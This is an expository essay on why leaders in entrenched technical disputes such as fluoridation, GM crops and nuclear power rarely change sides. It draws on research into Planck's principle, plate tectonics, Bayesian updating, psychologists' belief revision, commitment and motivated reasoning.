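# How people in entrenched technical disputes come to change sides

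## What counts as changing sides in a technical dispute?

A person changes sides in a dispute by publicly giving up a position they have defended, whether or not they then join their opponents. A convert is someone who goes on to argue for the position they once opposed. A public dispute about science or technology is entrenched once it has lasted for years and the sides have public spokespeople, organisations and reputations at stake. People have argued about fluoride in drinking water since the 1950s and about nuclear power since the 1960s, and more recently about genetically modified crops, climate change and the dangers of artificial intelligence. A few of the people who lead the sides do switch, but the social scientist Brian Martin (2014) writes in *The controversy manual* that leading figures "hardly ever switch sides".

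One of the best-known converts is the British environmental writer Mark Lynas. In the mid-1990s he helped start the campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops, whose DNA scientists have altered in the laboratory. He opened his speech to the Oxford Farming Conference on 3 January 2013 by apologising for having spent several years "ripping up GM crops" (Lynas, 2013, *Mark Lynas on the benefits of GM*). He then blamed the campaign for holding back techniques that could make safe food easier to get and reduce pesticide and fertiliser use, according to Food Manufacture's *‘I was wrong to trash GM’* (2013).

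Lynas had begun to change his mind at least four years before he apologized in that speech. He had written an article against GM crops for the Guardian, and a flurry of critical online comments led him to look hard at the subject from 2008, according to The Packer's *Ex-GMO Foe Mark Lynas Defends Commercial Agriculture*.

People's public statements can differ from their beliefs in other ways too. Martin (2012), in *Controversies*, observes that leaders sometimes adjust their public statements to fit their side's standard line. He regards this as an adaptation for the sake of the cause, not as deliberate deception. He adds that people who keep repeating a claim often come to believe it. A public statement is therefore weak evidence of what the speaker thought a year earlier, and people may never voice their private doubts in public.

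Changing sides can also involve leaving a faction, a group that shares a position and also shares friends, funders, employers or outlets. People can give up the position without leaving all of the rest. Lynas gave up his opposition to GM crops but went on calling himself an environmentalist. The Belfer Center's *Persecuting Biotechnology* quotes him telling the Oxford audience that he hoped "to become a better environmentalist". By contrast, three engineers at General Electric, Dale Bridenbaugh, Richard Hubbard and Gregory Minor, changed employer, public position and allies more or less together. In 1976 they resigned from the company, which built nuclear power plants, and criticised nuclear power in public. Martin recounts that they became celebrities in the movement against it.

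### Kinds of change

Conversion is the easiest change to see, because the convert usually announces it. John Colquhoun, a dental officer in New Zealand, supported fluoridation until a world tour to study the latest research changed his mind, and he became a leader of the movement against it. Martin presents this case as a rare exception, but points out that Colquhoun had not been a very prominent supporter.

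Slow drift is much harder to detect. The person shifts by small steps over many years and never announces a change, so an observer would have to compare old and new statements to notice it, and the person may not notice it either. Drift counts as changing sides only if the person eventually disowns the old position, which many people have no reason to do.

A person who changes their mind may also just drop out of the debate. Martin considers this the most likely outcome when a leader comes to a different conclusion. People also drop out because they are tired, ill, or busy with something else, which makes changes of mind hard to tally. Silence does not qualify as changing sides under the definition above, because the person has given up nothing in public. Any count of known converts will therefore miss some people whose beliefs changed, though nobody can say how many.

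Others announce that they no longer hold the position but do not take up the opposing one. This counts as changing sides. It is awkward for them because in a polarised dispute there is "very little place", in Martin's words, for someone who finds valuable ideas on both sides. Journalists also prefer speakers who are identifiably on one of the standard sides, so people who leave without joining the opponents probably get less attention than converts.

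Finally, some people revise a date or a number but keep their position. Someone who expected a disaster by 2030 may now expect it by 2045 and be just as convinced it is coming. Martin's example is a promoter of fluoridation who decides that, because people already get fluoride from food, half the standard concentration of one part per million might be enough. That promoter still favours fluoridation, but opponents would seize on the revision as a sign of weakness, which is why Martin thinks a public campaigner could not risk voicing it. Outsiders also sometimes mistake a new argument for a new position. Tobacco companies defended cigarettes for decades by arguing that nobody had proved that smoking caused lung cancer, and once they had mostly lost that argument, they defended them by arguing that people have a right to smoke.

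### Why technical disputes become entrenched

Entrenched technical disputes are usually about several issues at once, so changing sides takes more than accepting a single result. The fluoridation dispute has four main issues: how much fluoride helps teeth, what harm it does, whether it is ethical to treat a whole population through its water, and who should decide. Someone who judged each issue separately could arrive at any of sixteen combinations of yes and no. Martin found that leading partisans were either in favour on all four issues or opposed on all four. Nobody argued, for instance, that the benefits were minimal but that there were no risks. A campaigner who changes position on only one issue therefore has no established group to join.

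Values hold these bundles together. Martin (2014) explains in *Why do some controversies persist despite the evidence?* that both sides of the fluoridation dispute care about protecting people but have different people in mind. Supporters think of poor families who cannot afford good dental care, while opponents think of those whom an uncontrolled dose might harm. *Scientific Controversies as Proxy Politics*, in Issues in Science and Technology, traces the dispute over GM crops to rival views of how societies should organise food production, which a new safety study does little to settle. It rejects the idea that one side has the facts and the other only emotion.

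The two sides also disagree about who bears the burden of proof, that is, which side loses if the question stays open. Each demands proof that the other is unlikely to provide. Supporters of fluoridation consider the evidence of benefit overwhelming and see no evidence of significant harm, so they won't reconsider until critics produce convincing evidence. Critics see flaws in the evidence of benefit and worrying signs of harm, so they ask supporters to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt.

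Martin shows how this works in scientific papers on whether nitrogen oxides from a large fleet of supersonic passenger aircraft would damage the ozone layer. Johnston assumed that he needed only to show at least a small risk, and he chose technical assumptions that made the danger look larger. Goldsmith and colleagues assumed that they needed only to show that a significant threat was unlikely, and they chose technical assumptions that made the danger look smaller. Both sides could show what they set out to show without settling the dispute.

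The same thing happened in Oxford in January 2013. Lynas told his audience that people had eaten three trillion GM meals without a single substantiated case of harm, so it was up to critics to produce one. Tom Macmillan of the Soil Association, which promotes organic farming, replied the same day. According to Farming News' *GM debate flares up in Oxford*, he accused Lynas of abandoning the precautionary principle, the idea that those who introduce a technology should show it is safe before others have to show it is dangerous. Macmillan's evidence was about British wildlife, American pesticide use and promised benefits that GM crops had failed to deliver. The two men made opposing claims about the same fact only on pesticides, and both could have been right about the rest.

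Martin concludes from cases like these that new evidence seldom makes much difference. That seems too strong as a general rule, and one of his own examples counts against it. In the 1950s critics of smoking had to prove that it was harmful. As studies of disease in large populations accumulated and campaigners organised, the burden of proof shifted to the companies, which had to show that smoking was safe. Evidence contributed a good deal to that shift, even though the companies went on disputing it. Martin's claim holds up better for the leading partisans than for the doctors, officials and members of the public watching them. He says that his account of leaders is based on his observation of a range of controversies, and that the subject needs much more research.

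### How controversies end

Disputes often end without anyone changing sides. The standard work on how they end, *Scientific Controversies*, edited by the philosophers H. Tristram Engelhardt and Caplan (1987), examines four cases: the supposed cancer drug Laetrile, the classification of homosexuality as a disease, workplace safety standards, and nuclear power. Its contributors call the end of a controversy "closure". Tom Beauchamp warns in his chapter, *Ethical theory and the problem of closure* (1987), that the word covers both a final resolution and an ending that stops short of resolution or truth.

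Another contributor, Ernan McMullin, separated three endings, which Vallverdú (2005), in *¿Cómo finalizan las controversias?*, summarises. In a resolution, evidence and reasoning settle the matter. In what McMullin calls closure, in a narrower sense of the word, something outside the science ends the dispute, such as a new law. In abandonment, the participants lose interest or die. Beauchamp's list is longer and more useful for present purposes:

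- Sound argument: one side's case proves correct, and the others accept it.
- Procedure: the parties follow steps laid down in advance and treat the outcome as final.
- Negotiation: the parties strike a deal that serves their interests.
- Natural death: people turn to other questions and forget this one.
- Consensus: the participants agree that the results so far are good enough to stop arguing, although no argument has been decisive.

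Sound argument is the only way of ending a dispute that requires anyone to change a belief. When a town votes on fluoridation, the vote decides what happens to the water, but the losing side can keep its beliefs. Some towns have voted fluoridation in and later voted it out. Consensus is a borderline case, because some of those who agree to stop will have been persuaded and others will just have had enough. Philosophers disagree about how much it matters whether people were persuaded. Robert Fogelin argued that rational argument cannot resolve the deepest disagreements, and Richard Feldman replied that it can resolve them in the same way as everyday ones. Henderson (2020), in *Resolution of Deep Disagreement*, answers that Feldman's optimism rests on a shallow idea of resolution, and that consensus alone is not enough.

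Official positions can also change without any change of belief. Several European governments banned the sweetener saccharin, partly to protect their sugar industries. They allowed it again during both world wars, when sugar was scarce, and banned it between the wars. According to Vallverdú, the supply of sugar and the revenue from it explain these reversals better than any discovery about saccharin's safety.

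Disputes that end this way can reopen. Regulation and standard dairy practice closed the dispute over pasteurised milk, but Martin notes that supporters of raw milk have since resurfaced. A partisan's claim that a dispute has ended is also weak evidence that it has. ISAAA's *Environmental Activist Apologizes for his Anti-biotech Role* quotes Lynas's announcement in his speech that "the GM debate is over," which Macmillan disputed within hours.

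### Why good reasoning can leave people further apart

Suppose that argument is all that matters, and that everyone involved is careful and honest. They may still end up further apart after seeing the same evidence. The standard account of how a careful person should respond to evidence is Bayesian updating, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Thomas Bayes. It starts from a credence, which is how probable a person thinks a claim is, from 0 to 100%. The calculation is easiest with odds, the chance that the claim is true set against the chance that it is false:

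new odds = old odds × (how likely the evidence is if the claim is true ÷ how likely it is if the claim is false)

Ana and Ben disagree about whether a technology is dangerous. Ana's credence that it is dangerous is 0.1%, or odds of 1 to 999. Ben's is 20%, or 1 to 4. They then see a study whose result they agree is ten times more likely if the danger is real than if it isn't, so each multiplies their odds by ten. Ana's odds become 10 to 999, a credence of about 1%, and Ben's become 10 to 4, about 71%. The gap between them has grown from about 20 percentage points to about 70, though neither has made a mistake.

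More evidence would eventually bring them into agreement. The table shows what would happen with further studies, each independent of the others and as strong as the first.

| Studies seen | Ana's credence | Ben's credence | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 20% | 20 |
| 1 | 1% | 71% | 70 |
| 2 | 9% | 96% | 87 |
| 3 | 50% | 99.6% | 50 |
| 4 | 91% | 99.96% | 9 |

A public position is usually a yes or a no, but a credence can be anywhere in between. After one study, Ben has gone from thinking the danger unlikely to thinking it likely. If he had argued publicly that there was nothing to worry about, he would now have reason to change sides. Ana's credence has moved just as far by the Bayesian measure, but she still thinks the danger very unlikely, and Ben may think she ignores evidence.

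In the example, Ana and Ben agree on how strong the study is, but people in real disputes often disagree about that. Martin imagines a new study of hip fractures in towns with and without fluoridated water, and expects whichever side dislikes the result to call the study flawed and the researchers biased. If Ana considered the result only twice as likely if the danger were real as if it were not, she would move from 0.1% to 0.2%. Her new credence would be the same whether she had fairly judged a weak study or dodged a strong one.

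## How often do scientists change their minds, or must a field wait for its elders to die?

The German physicist Max Planck wrote in his autobiography that a new scientific truth wins because "its opponents eventually die" and a younger generation grows up used to it. People now call this Planck's principle. It claims both that opponents of a new theory rarely convert and that young scientists accept the theory more readily than old ones. Researchers have mostly tested the claim about age, because scientists' birth dates are easier to find than evidence that they changed their minds.

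Planck's own experience is a poor example of his principle. He had in mind his early work on the second law of thermodynamics, which a rival school of physicists and chemists rejected. The sociologist Peter Messeri found in *Age Differences in the Reception of New Scientific Theories* (1988) that little more than ten years passed between Planck's first failed attempts to get a hearing and general acceptance of his thesis. Wilhelm Ostwald, a leader of the rival school, was only five years older than Planck. Ludwig Boltzmann, whose work did a lot to persuade other scientists, was fourteen years older than Planck.

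### Are older scientists slower to accept a new theory?

*Planck's Principle* (Hull, Tessner and Diamond, 1978), the best-known test, examined how quickly British scientists accepted the evolution of species after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. It followed the written opinions of 78 scientists over ten years, according to the medical humanities journal Hektoen International. Among the large majority who had accepted evolution by 1869, a scientist's age in 1859 did not predict how soon he accepted it. The few who still had not accepted it after 1869 were on average almost ten years older than those who had.

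Hektoen International concludes that age had no influence. That is too strong, because the last holdouts were older, but the evidence still counts more against Planck's view than for it. Ten years is too short for a new generation to replace the old one, so most of the scientists who accepted evolution in that decade must have changed their minds, or made them up for the first time, in mid-career.

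McCann studied chemistry papers written between 1760 and 1795, when Antoine Lavoisier's theory of oxygen replaced an older account of burning. Over the whole period, younger authors were more likely to use the new theory, but the first converts, in the 1770s, were middle-aged men with close ties to Lavoisier. Younger authors became more likely than older ones to use it only after 1785.

The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that young scientists are more willing to try new ideas. Mikko Packalen and Jay Bhattacharya found this in biomedical research and wrote that "perhaps Charles Darwin and Max Planck were right," according to Diverse: Issues In Higher Education. But scientists can try a new idea without abandoning an old one, and young scientists often have no old idea to abandon.

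### Plate tectonics

Geology is the clearest case of a science that reversed itself quickly. In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had drifted apart, and in the 1920s most geologists rejected the idea, often with contempt. They had some good reasons. The physicist James Trefil points out that Wegener had no mechanism that could move a continent, and that some features of his theory were false. Geologists today accept a different theory, plate tectonics, which holds that the Earth's outer shell consists of large plates that move slowly over the mantle.

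The evidence for continental drift came in two waves, the first from magnetism in old rocks. As lava cools, it becomes weakly magnetised in the direction of the Earth's magnetic field. *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution* recounts how a more sensitive magnetometer let researchers in the 1950s use old rocks to work out where the north pole had been in earlier ages. The British geophysicist Keith Runcorn at first thought that the pole had wandered while the continents stayed put. He changed his mind when rocks from Europe and North America gave two different paths for the same pole, which made sense if the continents had moved relative to each other. Few geologists followed him. The method was new to them, and rocks can lose or change their magnetisation over millions of years.

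The second wave came from the sea floor in the mid-1960s. Researchers found matching patterns of magnetic stripes in the rock on either side of the mid-ocean ridges. New rock evidently formed at the ridges, recorded the direction of the Earth's magnetic field, which reverses from time to time, and then moved away on both sides. Earthquake studies also supported this explanation. Trefil estimates that the switch that followed took less than five years, and Messeri found that the great majority of earth scientists had adopted plate tectonics by the early 1970s. *Acceptance of Plate Tectonic Theory by Geologists* (1978), a survey of American geologists by Nitecki and colleagues, found that most of those who replied accepted the theory.

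Deaths and retirements can't account for a change that fast. If careers last forty years and people of all ages are equally common, about an eighth of a field leaves in five years and a quarter in ten. Newcomers could still change the majority view in a fast-growing field, so it helps to follow individuals. Messeri followed 96 North American earth scientists who worked on relevant subjects in the 1960s and early 1970s. He read their publications to find the year each began working from the assumption that the crust moves.

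The earliest adopters were the older scientists. Those who had switched by 1963 were on average nineteen years further into their careers than those who had not, and for those who switched in 1964 the gap was twenty-three years. The gap began to shrink in 1966, when opinion in the field turned, and later the young switched faster. Messeri attributes this pattern to risk. Adopting a theory that most of the field still rejects can damage a career, and a professor with a secure post has less to fear than someone looking for a first job. Once the theory is respectable, adopting it carries little risk for anyone, and the young move faster because they have less invested in the old view. This would also explain why the chemists around Lavoisier were middle-aged.

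The Canadian geophysicist J. Tuzo Wilson argued against continental drift through the 1950s, preferring the older theory that mountains form because the Earth is shrinking. He changed his mind in the early 1960s, when he was in his fifties and eminent. In 1965 he described a new kind of fault, along which plates slide past each other, and earthquake records soon confirmed this. Lipps (1993), in *Darwin-L Message Log 3:17 (November 1993)*, calls him an important figure in developing the theory and remembers that the idea "caught on fast". The British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys, just as eminent, rejected continental drift for the rest of his life.

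In *The “revolution” of Plate Tectonics* (2019), Xavier Le Pichon, who took part in these events, writes that geologists adopted the model en masse before anyone had demonstrated it. Several major observations still seemed to contradict it, and researchers put them "on the back burner" until they could explain them. He describes them as weighing what fitted the model against what did not. This roughly matches Bayesian updating, in which a person can become confident in a claim while some of the evidence still points the other way.

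The cases of Darwin, Lavoisier and plate tectonics probably make scientists look readier to change their minds than they usually are, because historians study revolutions that succeeded. If senior scientists once blocked a good theory so thoroughly that it never came back, it would not appear in historians' samples.

### What happens to a field when its leader dies?

Most research does not involve a revolution, and Planck might be right about research of that kind. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, using the deaths of prominent scientists. They started from a list of 12,935 elite life scientists in the United States, chosen for achievements such as grants, citations, patents and prizes. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at a median age of 61.

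For each dead scientist, the economists identified the small subfields in which he or she had recently been working, using an algorithm that groups papers by subject matter and ignores who wrote them or who cited whom. That gave 3,076 subfields. They compared these with 31,142 subfields of similar scientists who were still alive, matched on the scientist's age and on the journal, year, number of authors and citations of a key paper. A subfield might grow or shrink for reasons unrelated to a death, so they measured how much output changed after a death compared with the change in the matched subfields over the same years.

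Papers by the dead scientist's former co-authors fell by 20.7%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. After five years, the increase was enough to offset the decline. The increase among non-collaborators was greatest, at about 38%, for papers that ended up in the top 1% for citations. There was no increase for papers in the bottom quarter.

The new work came mainly from outsiders who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, not from the dead scientist's established rivals. The stars had not been keeping outsiders away by controlling money or journals, since in the five years before their deaths only three of the 452 sat on the government panels that judge grant applications, and only three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think the prospect of challenging a leading figure deters outsiders. In line with this, the increase was about 13% where the dead scientist had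 an above-average citation record and too small to distinguish from zero elsewhere.

Azoulay and colleagues conclude that their results "lend credence" to Planck's remark. The results do support it as far as it concerns who enters a field, but the study didn't measure what anyone believed. It counted papers on a subject, and a paper counts the same whether it supports the dead scientist's theory, attacks it or ignores it. A former co-author who publishes less may have lost a friend, a laboratory or a source of ideas without changing their mind. Outsiders who enter the field have usually never defended the dead scientist's position, so they aren't changing sides. They didn't need to disagree with that position either. Azoulay and colleagues say that the new papers do not necessarily overturn the accepted view, and a measure of how disruptive the papers were suggests that most added to earlier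 approaches without replacing them.

The newcomers were mostly experienced scientists from neighbouring subjects, not the new generation in Planck's remark. Only about 1% of the papers in the subfields came from people publishing for the first time. The newcomers' total output did not rise, so they were moving effort from one subject to another. A powerful scientist can evidently hold back a subfield, which affects how fast ideas spread, but we cannot tell from this whether the people already working there could have been persuaded.

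### Measuring changes of belief directly

Alexander McDiarmid and colleagues tested whether psychologists change their minds by asking how confident they were, showing them new evidence and asking again. They did this while large projects were repeating well-known experiments and failing to reproduce many of them. The study appeared in Nature Human Behaviour in 2021, and McDiarmid's dissertation from the same year, *Psychologists Substantially (but Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence*, gives the details.

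The analysis covered 1,096 psychologists, from graduate students upwards. Each read summaries of up to three published findings that other teams were about to retest with much larger samples. For each finding, they estimated the size of the effect and the probability that it was more than trivially small. Twelve to eighteen months later, once the new results were public, they read a summary of those results and made both estimates again.

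McDiarmid then worked out how a perfect Bayesian would have answered. He turned each psychologist's first answers into a bell curve of possible effect sizes, centred on their best guess, with a width set by the probability they had stated. He drew a second curve for the new result and averaged the two, giving more weight to the narrower one. Suppose someone guesses an effect of 0.25 on a standard scale and is 85% sure that it exceeds 0.1, the threshold for "trivial". A large new study then finds 0.05, with a small margin of error. In the combined curve, the probability that the effect exceeds 0.1 is 27%.

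The table gives the average credence that an effect was more than trivial.

| What the new result called for | Before | After | Bayesian answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less confidence | 63% | 28% | 5% |
| More confidence | 68% | 80% | 97% |

The psychologists moved about 60% of the way to the Bayesian answer when the evidence went against a finding, and about 40% of the way when it supported one. The 60% shift was enough to move the average answer from "probably real" to "probably not". The shortfall looks worse when measured in odds, as in Ana and Ben's case. A person who moves from 63% to 28% has divided the odds by a little over four, while the Bayesian answer would have divided them by about thirty.

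The psychologists may have had good reasons to discount the new studies. A repeated experiment is never exactly the same as the original, though the Bayesian calculation assumes it is. McDiarmid checked this by looking only at cases where the psychologist had called the new study high in quality and only slightly different from the original. In those cases, the average credence after bad news was 17%, compared with a Bayesian answer of 4%. So doubts about the new studies explain part of the gap but probably not all of it. Assuming that each person's beliefs formed a bell curve could also exaggerate the gap, though McDiarmid calculates that the curves would have to be nearly three times narrower to remove it.

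Stubborn attachment to a favoured result did not explain much either. Psychologists who said they wanted a finding to hold up lowered their confidence more than others did when the evidence went against it, mainly because they had started out more confident. Among those who started at the same level, the ones who cared more ended up only slightly more confident. There was no clear sign that they turned against the new studies' methods after seeing unwelcome results. Those who rated themselves experts on bias updated no better than anyone else, while those who scored higher on an intellectual humility questionnaire did a little better. UC Merced's *Smaldino Studies Change in Psychologists’ Beliefs in New Study* (2021) reports that the psychologists were good at predicting their own shifts, and that when they were wrong, they had underestimated how much they would move.

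This is the best direct evidence that scientists change their minds in response to new findings, but the conditions made it easy to do so. Most participants were presumably judging other people's experiments, in a questionnaire, with no audience or allies to disappoint. They may also have guessed what the survey was about and tried to look open-minded. An adversarial collaboration, in which opponents design and run a study together, tests people who have more to lose.

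Other measurements suggest that scientists revise their beliefs in the right direction, but often only roughly. In *How do psychology researchers interpret the results of multiple replication studies?* (2023), van den Akker, Wicherts and colleagues gave psychology researchers the results of four imaginary experiments on one theory. The researchers' belief in the theory rose with the number of statistically significant results, and they gave more weight to a close repeat of an experiment than to a looser one.

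*Subjective evidence evaluation survey for many-analysts studies* (2024) describes a project in which many teams analysed the same data on whether religious people report greater well-being. After their analysis, 45% of the teams rated the hypothesis more plausible than before, 10% rated it less plausible and 45% rated it the same. The share who considered it likely rose from 74% to 95%. The scale had only four steps and most teams started near the top, so some teams may have become more or less sure without changing their answer.

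### What do scientists say changed their minds?

In 2008 the website Edge asked scientists and other thinkers what they had changed their minds about and why, and well over a hundred replied. Some cited evidence, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, who had assumed that human evolution more or less stopped by the time people took up farming. He began to doubt this when geneticists reported signs of more recent natural selection. But Sharon Begley, who wrote about the collection for Newsweek, was struck by how few contributors gave new evidence as their reason. Many of the changes she read about were in opinions or values.

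The Edge collection can't show how often scientists change their minds, because Edge asked only for changes of mind and nobody wrote in to report having none. Contributors could also choose a safe subject. A physicist who announces a new view of space travel risks less than one who disowns the theory he is known for, and only a few researchers have publicly declared that they have lost confidence in their own papers. Still, Begley's observation is a useful check on the questionnaire studies. McDiarmid gave people evidence and measured whether their views shifted, which doesn't show how often evidence is what changes people's views in ordinary life.

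### What rate do these studies support?

How often scientists change their minds depends heavily on the question. On a narrow factual question, such as whether a particular experimental effect exists, a large new study shifts the average specialist's belief about half as far as it should, which is often enough to turn a "probably yes" into a "probably no". When the question is a broad theory within a single science, most specialists can come to accept it within five to ten years, including some who had publicly opposed it. That seems to require several kinds of evidence that agree, which can take a long time to arrive. Geologists came to accept continental drift in about five years, but this happened more than fifty years after Wegener proposed it.

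None of these studies measures how often the leaders of entrenched public disputes change sides. Martin's impression that they hardly ever do is the best estimate available, and there are reasons to expect them to change their minds less than the psychologists or the geologists did. A geologist who accepted moving plates did not have to leave an organisation he had founded to oppose them. Sea-floor stripes could also settle most of the geologists' dispute, but no single finding could settle the one over fluoridation.

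## What keeps people in a position, and when are they right to stay?

The psychologists who filled in McDiarmid's questionnaire could change their answers unnoticed, but campaigners can't do the same because they have already told the public what they think. The classic experiment on public commitment was about the lengths of lines, a much less controversial subject.

In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Deutsch and Gerard asked 101 students in New York which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The right answer was easy to see, but on two-thirds of the trials everyone else appeared to give the same wrong answer. In one version, the students sat in separate booths and saw the others' supposed answers as lights on a panel. Some of them first wrote down their own answer.

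| Before seeing the others' answers, the student | Wrong answers copied, out of a possible 24 |
|---|---|
| wrote nothing | 5.9 |
| wrote an answer on a pad and wiped it off after each trial | 3.9 |
| wrote an answer on an unsigned sheet that nobody would collect | 1.4 |
| wrote an answer on a signed sheet to hand in | 1.4 |

Writing an answer and then wiping it off cut the copying by a third, and leaving a permanent record cut it by about three-quarters. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that students with the unsigned sheet still felt that others could see it. Each row represents only 11 to 13 students, so the exact figures mean little. Commitment helped the students here because they had committed to a correct answer before they met a mistaken majority. The same pressure would presumably hold people to a wrong answer, though the experiment didn't test that.

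Belonging to a group, by contrast, made students copy more wrong answers. Deutsch and Gerard told another 15 students in booths that they were part of a team and that the most accurate teams would win theatre tickets. These students copied 12.5 wrong answers on average, more than twice as many as students without a team, even though every error hurt the team's chances. Seven of the 15 mentioned feeling an obligation to the others.

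A campaigner faces both pressures at once, and both usually push towards staying. When Martin interviewed leading scientists, doctors and dentists in the fluoridation dispute, he found that they identified with their own side and met their opponents only in hostile settings such as debates.

### Standing by a decision that went badly

People may also stay because leaving would mean admitting a bad decision. In *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (1976), Barry Staw had 240 students play an executive funding a company's two divisions. Some chose which division would get $10 million, and others learned that another executive had already chosen. They then saw five years of results, good or bad, and divided a further $20 million between the divisions. Students gave the most to the previously funded division when they had chosen it themselves and it had done badly. Staw's explanation was that they were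 trying to justify their first decision. Researchers call this pattern escalation of commitment.

Later studies have only partly supported Staw. Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, repeated the experiment online with 400 people. After bad results, people gave $8.4 million to a division they had chosen themselves and $7.0 million to one someone else had chosen. After good results, the figures were $11.5 million and $9.0 million. People favoured their own choices, but gave them less after bad results than after good ones, which is the reverse of what Staw found. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, found no escalation among 365 people, who put more money into the more promising projects.

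There is better support for the broader claim that people are more likely to persist with something if they have already put money and time into it. Jackson et al. (2018) cite a review of more than 160 studies, which found strong evidence for this. Overall, the evidence suggests that people are biased towards their own decisions, but it gives much less reason to think that failure itself makes them persist.

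Part of the bias seems to come from how people interpret the information they gather. In two experiments by Schultze et al. (2012), people responsible for the original decision evaluated this information in a way that favoured reinvesting, which explained some of their persistence.

### Reading mixed evidence

Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper studied biased reading in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979). They recruited 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. Each student read two invented studies of whether the death penalty deters murder, one finding that it does and the other that it doesn't. One study compared murder rates before and after states adopted the penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The experimenters switched which method produced which result, so a better method could not explain why each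 side favoured the study it did.

Both groups rated the study that agreed with them as more convincing and better conducted. At the end, both said they had become surer of their original views.

The second result is less reliable because it relied on students' own reports of how they had changed. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020), Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock ran three much larger experiments, including one modelled on the death penalty study. People's views moved slightly in the direction of the evidence they read, whichever side they had started on.

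Someone with good grounds for a belief has some reason to suspect a study that contradicts it, just as a grown man should doubt a bathroom scale that reads 20 kilograms when he steps on it. Such suspicion becomes a problem when the grounds are poor, or when the person discounts one unwelcome study after another without asking whether so many could all be wrong.

### Protecting an identity

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, argues that people often interpret evidence in whatever way keeps them in good standing with their own group, which he calls identity-protective reasoning. One person's opinion about gun laws has almost no effect on those laws, but an opinion their group rejects can lose them friends.

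In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), Kahan, Peters and colleagues gave 1,111 American adults a small table of numbers. For some, the table showed whether a skin cream cured a rash. Of the patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. So 75% of the cream's users improved, compared with 84% of the others, although the large number 223 makes the cream look good. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as crime figures for cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns.

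People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream problem. On the gun problem, their skill helped mainly when the right answer suited their politics, so the most numerate people were also the most divided. If this is right, experts in a technical dispute could be especially hard to persuade.

The claim about numeracy has not held up well. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large probability sample of Americans.

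Such experiments are also hard to interpret, because a person's politics usually go with beliefs about the facts. Someone who rejects a result may be protecting an identity or may just find the result implausible. In *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning* (2021), Tappin, Pennycook and Rand separated these two explanations statistically. Political identity did affect people's reasoning, but no more so among the sophisticated, who instead relied more on their existing factual beliefs. Experts are therefore probably no more tribal than other people, but they may rely more on what they already think they know.

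### Do corrections backfire?

In *When Corrections Fail* (2010), Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler gave students a mock news article suggesting that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion of 2003. Some versions added a correction citing an official report that there had been no stockpiles. Conservatives who read the correction became more likely to believe that Iraq had possessed the weapons. This became famous as the backfire effect, and many people took it to mean that arguing with opponents is counterproductive.

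Even the original paper did not find the backfire effect consistently. It appeared again for a claim about tax cuts, but a second test on Iraq with slightly different wording did not reproduce it among conservatives in general. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then looked for it on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people, and reported in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019) that no correction reliably made people more wrong. On the whole, people moved towards the facts, even unwelcome ones.

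The four researchers later worked together on *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (2020), in which they corrected false claims Donald Trump made during the 2016 campaign. His supporters' factual beliefs became more accurate, but they liked him just as much as before. A correction can change someone's belief about a fact without changing their larger position, particularly when the position never depended much on that fact.

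### Are some people more rigid than others?

Political psychologists have long argued about whether conservatives resist evidence more than liberals, whether both sides resist it equally, or whether people at the political extremes resist it most. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*, brought together defenders of all three views. They listed 44 ways researchers had measured rigidity and found only one that everyone on the team accepted, which was how far people shift their views when they see evidence.

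In the analysis, 6,181 Americans rated the accuracy of political statements from 0 to 100, such as that the economy does better under Democratic presidents. They then read evidence supporting each statement and rated the statement again. Depending on the topic, between 54% and 68% moved towards the evidence and between 11% and 25% moved away. Some of those who moved away may just have been answering inconsistently, but there is no way to tell how many without a comparison group that saw no evidence.

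Ideology made very little difference to how far people shifted on these questions. In the first of the two studies, liberals moved 20 points on average and conservatives 18. In the second, they moved 15 and 13. People with more extreme views moved slightly less. But the participants were ordinary citizens answering a survey, with no organisation or reputation at stake, and nobody checked whether they kept their new opinions.

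### *When Prophecy Fails*

The best-known account of people who did have a lot to lose is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. The psychologists and their paid observers secretly joined the group. According to the book, when neither the flood nor the saucers came, Martin announced that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the disaster. Members who had avoided publicity then began seeking converts.

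Festinger attributed such behaviour to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. Someone who has given up a job for a prophecy can relieve the discomfort by finding a reason the prophecy was right after all, and can feel surer of it by persuading others.

In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) uses newly unsealed archives to argue that the book's central claims are false and that its authors knew it. Martin's chief follower, the doctor Charles Laughead, had sent out her prediction months earlier, and a magazine had printed it. Three days before the predicted date, Riecken himself noted "a great deal of proselytizing". The group also treated Riecken as a spiritual authority. On the night the saucers failed to come, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. She wrote the message about the light only after he came back and announced that his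 doubts had gone. The group soon broke up.

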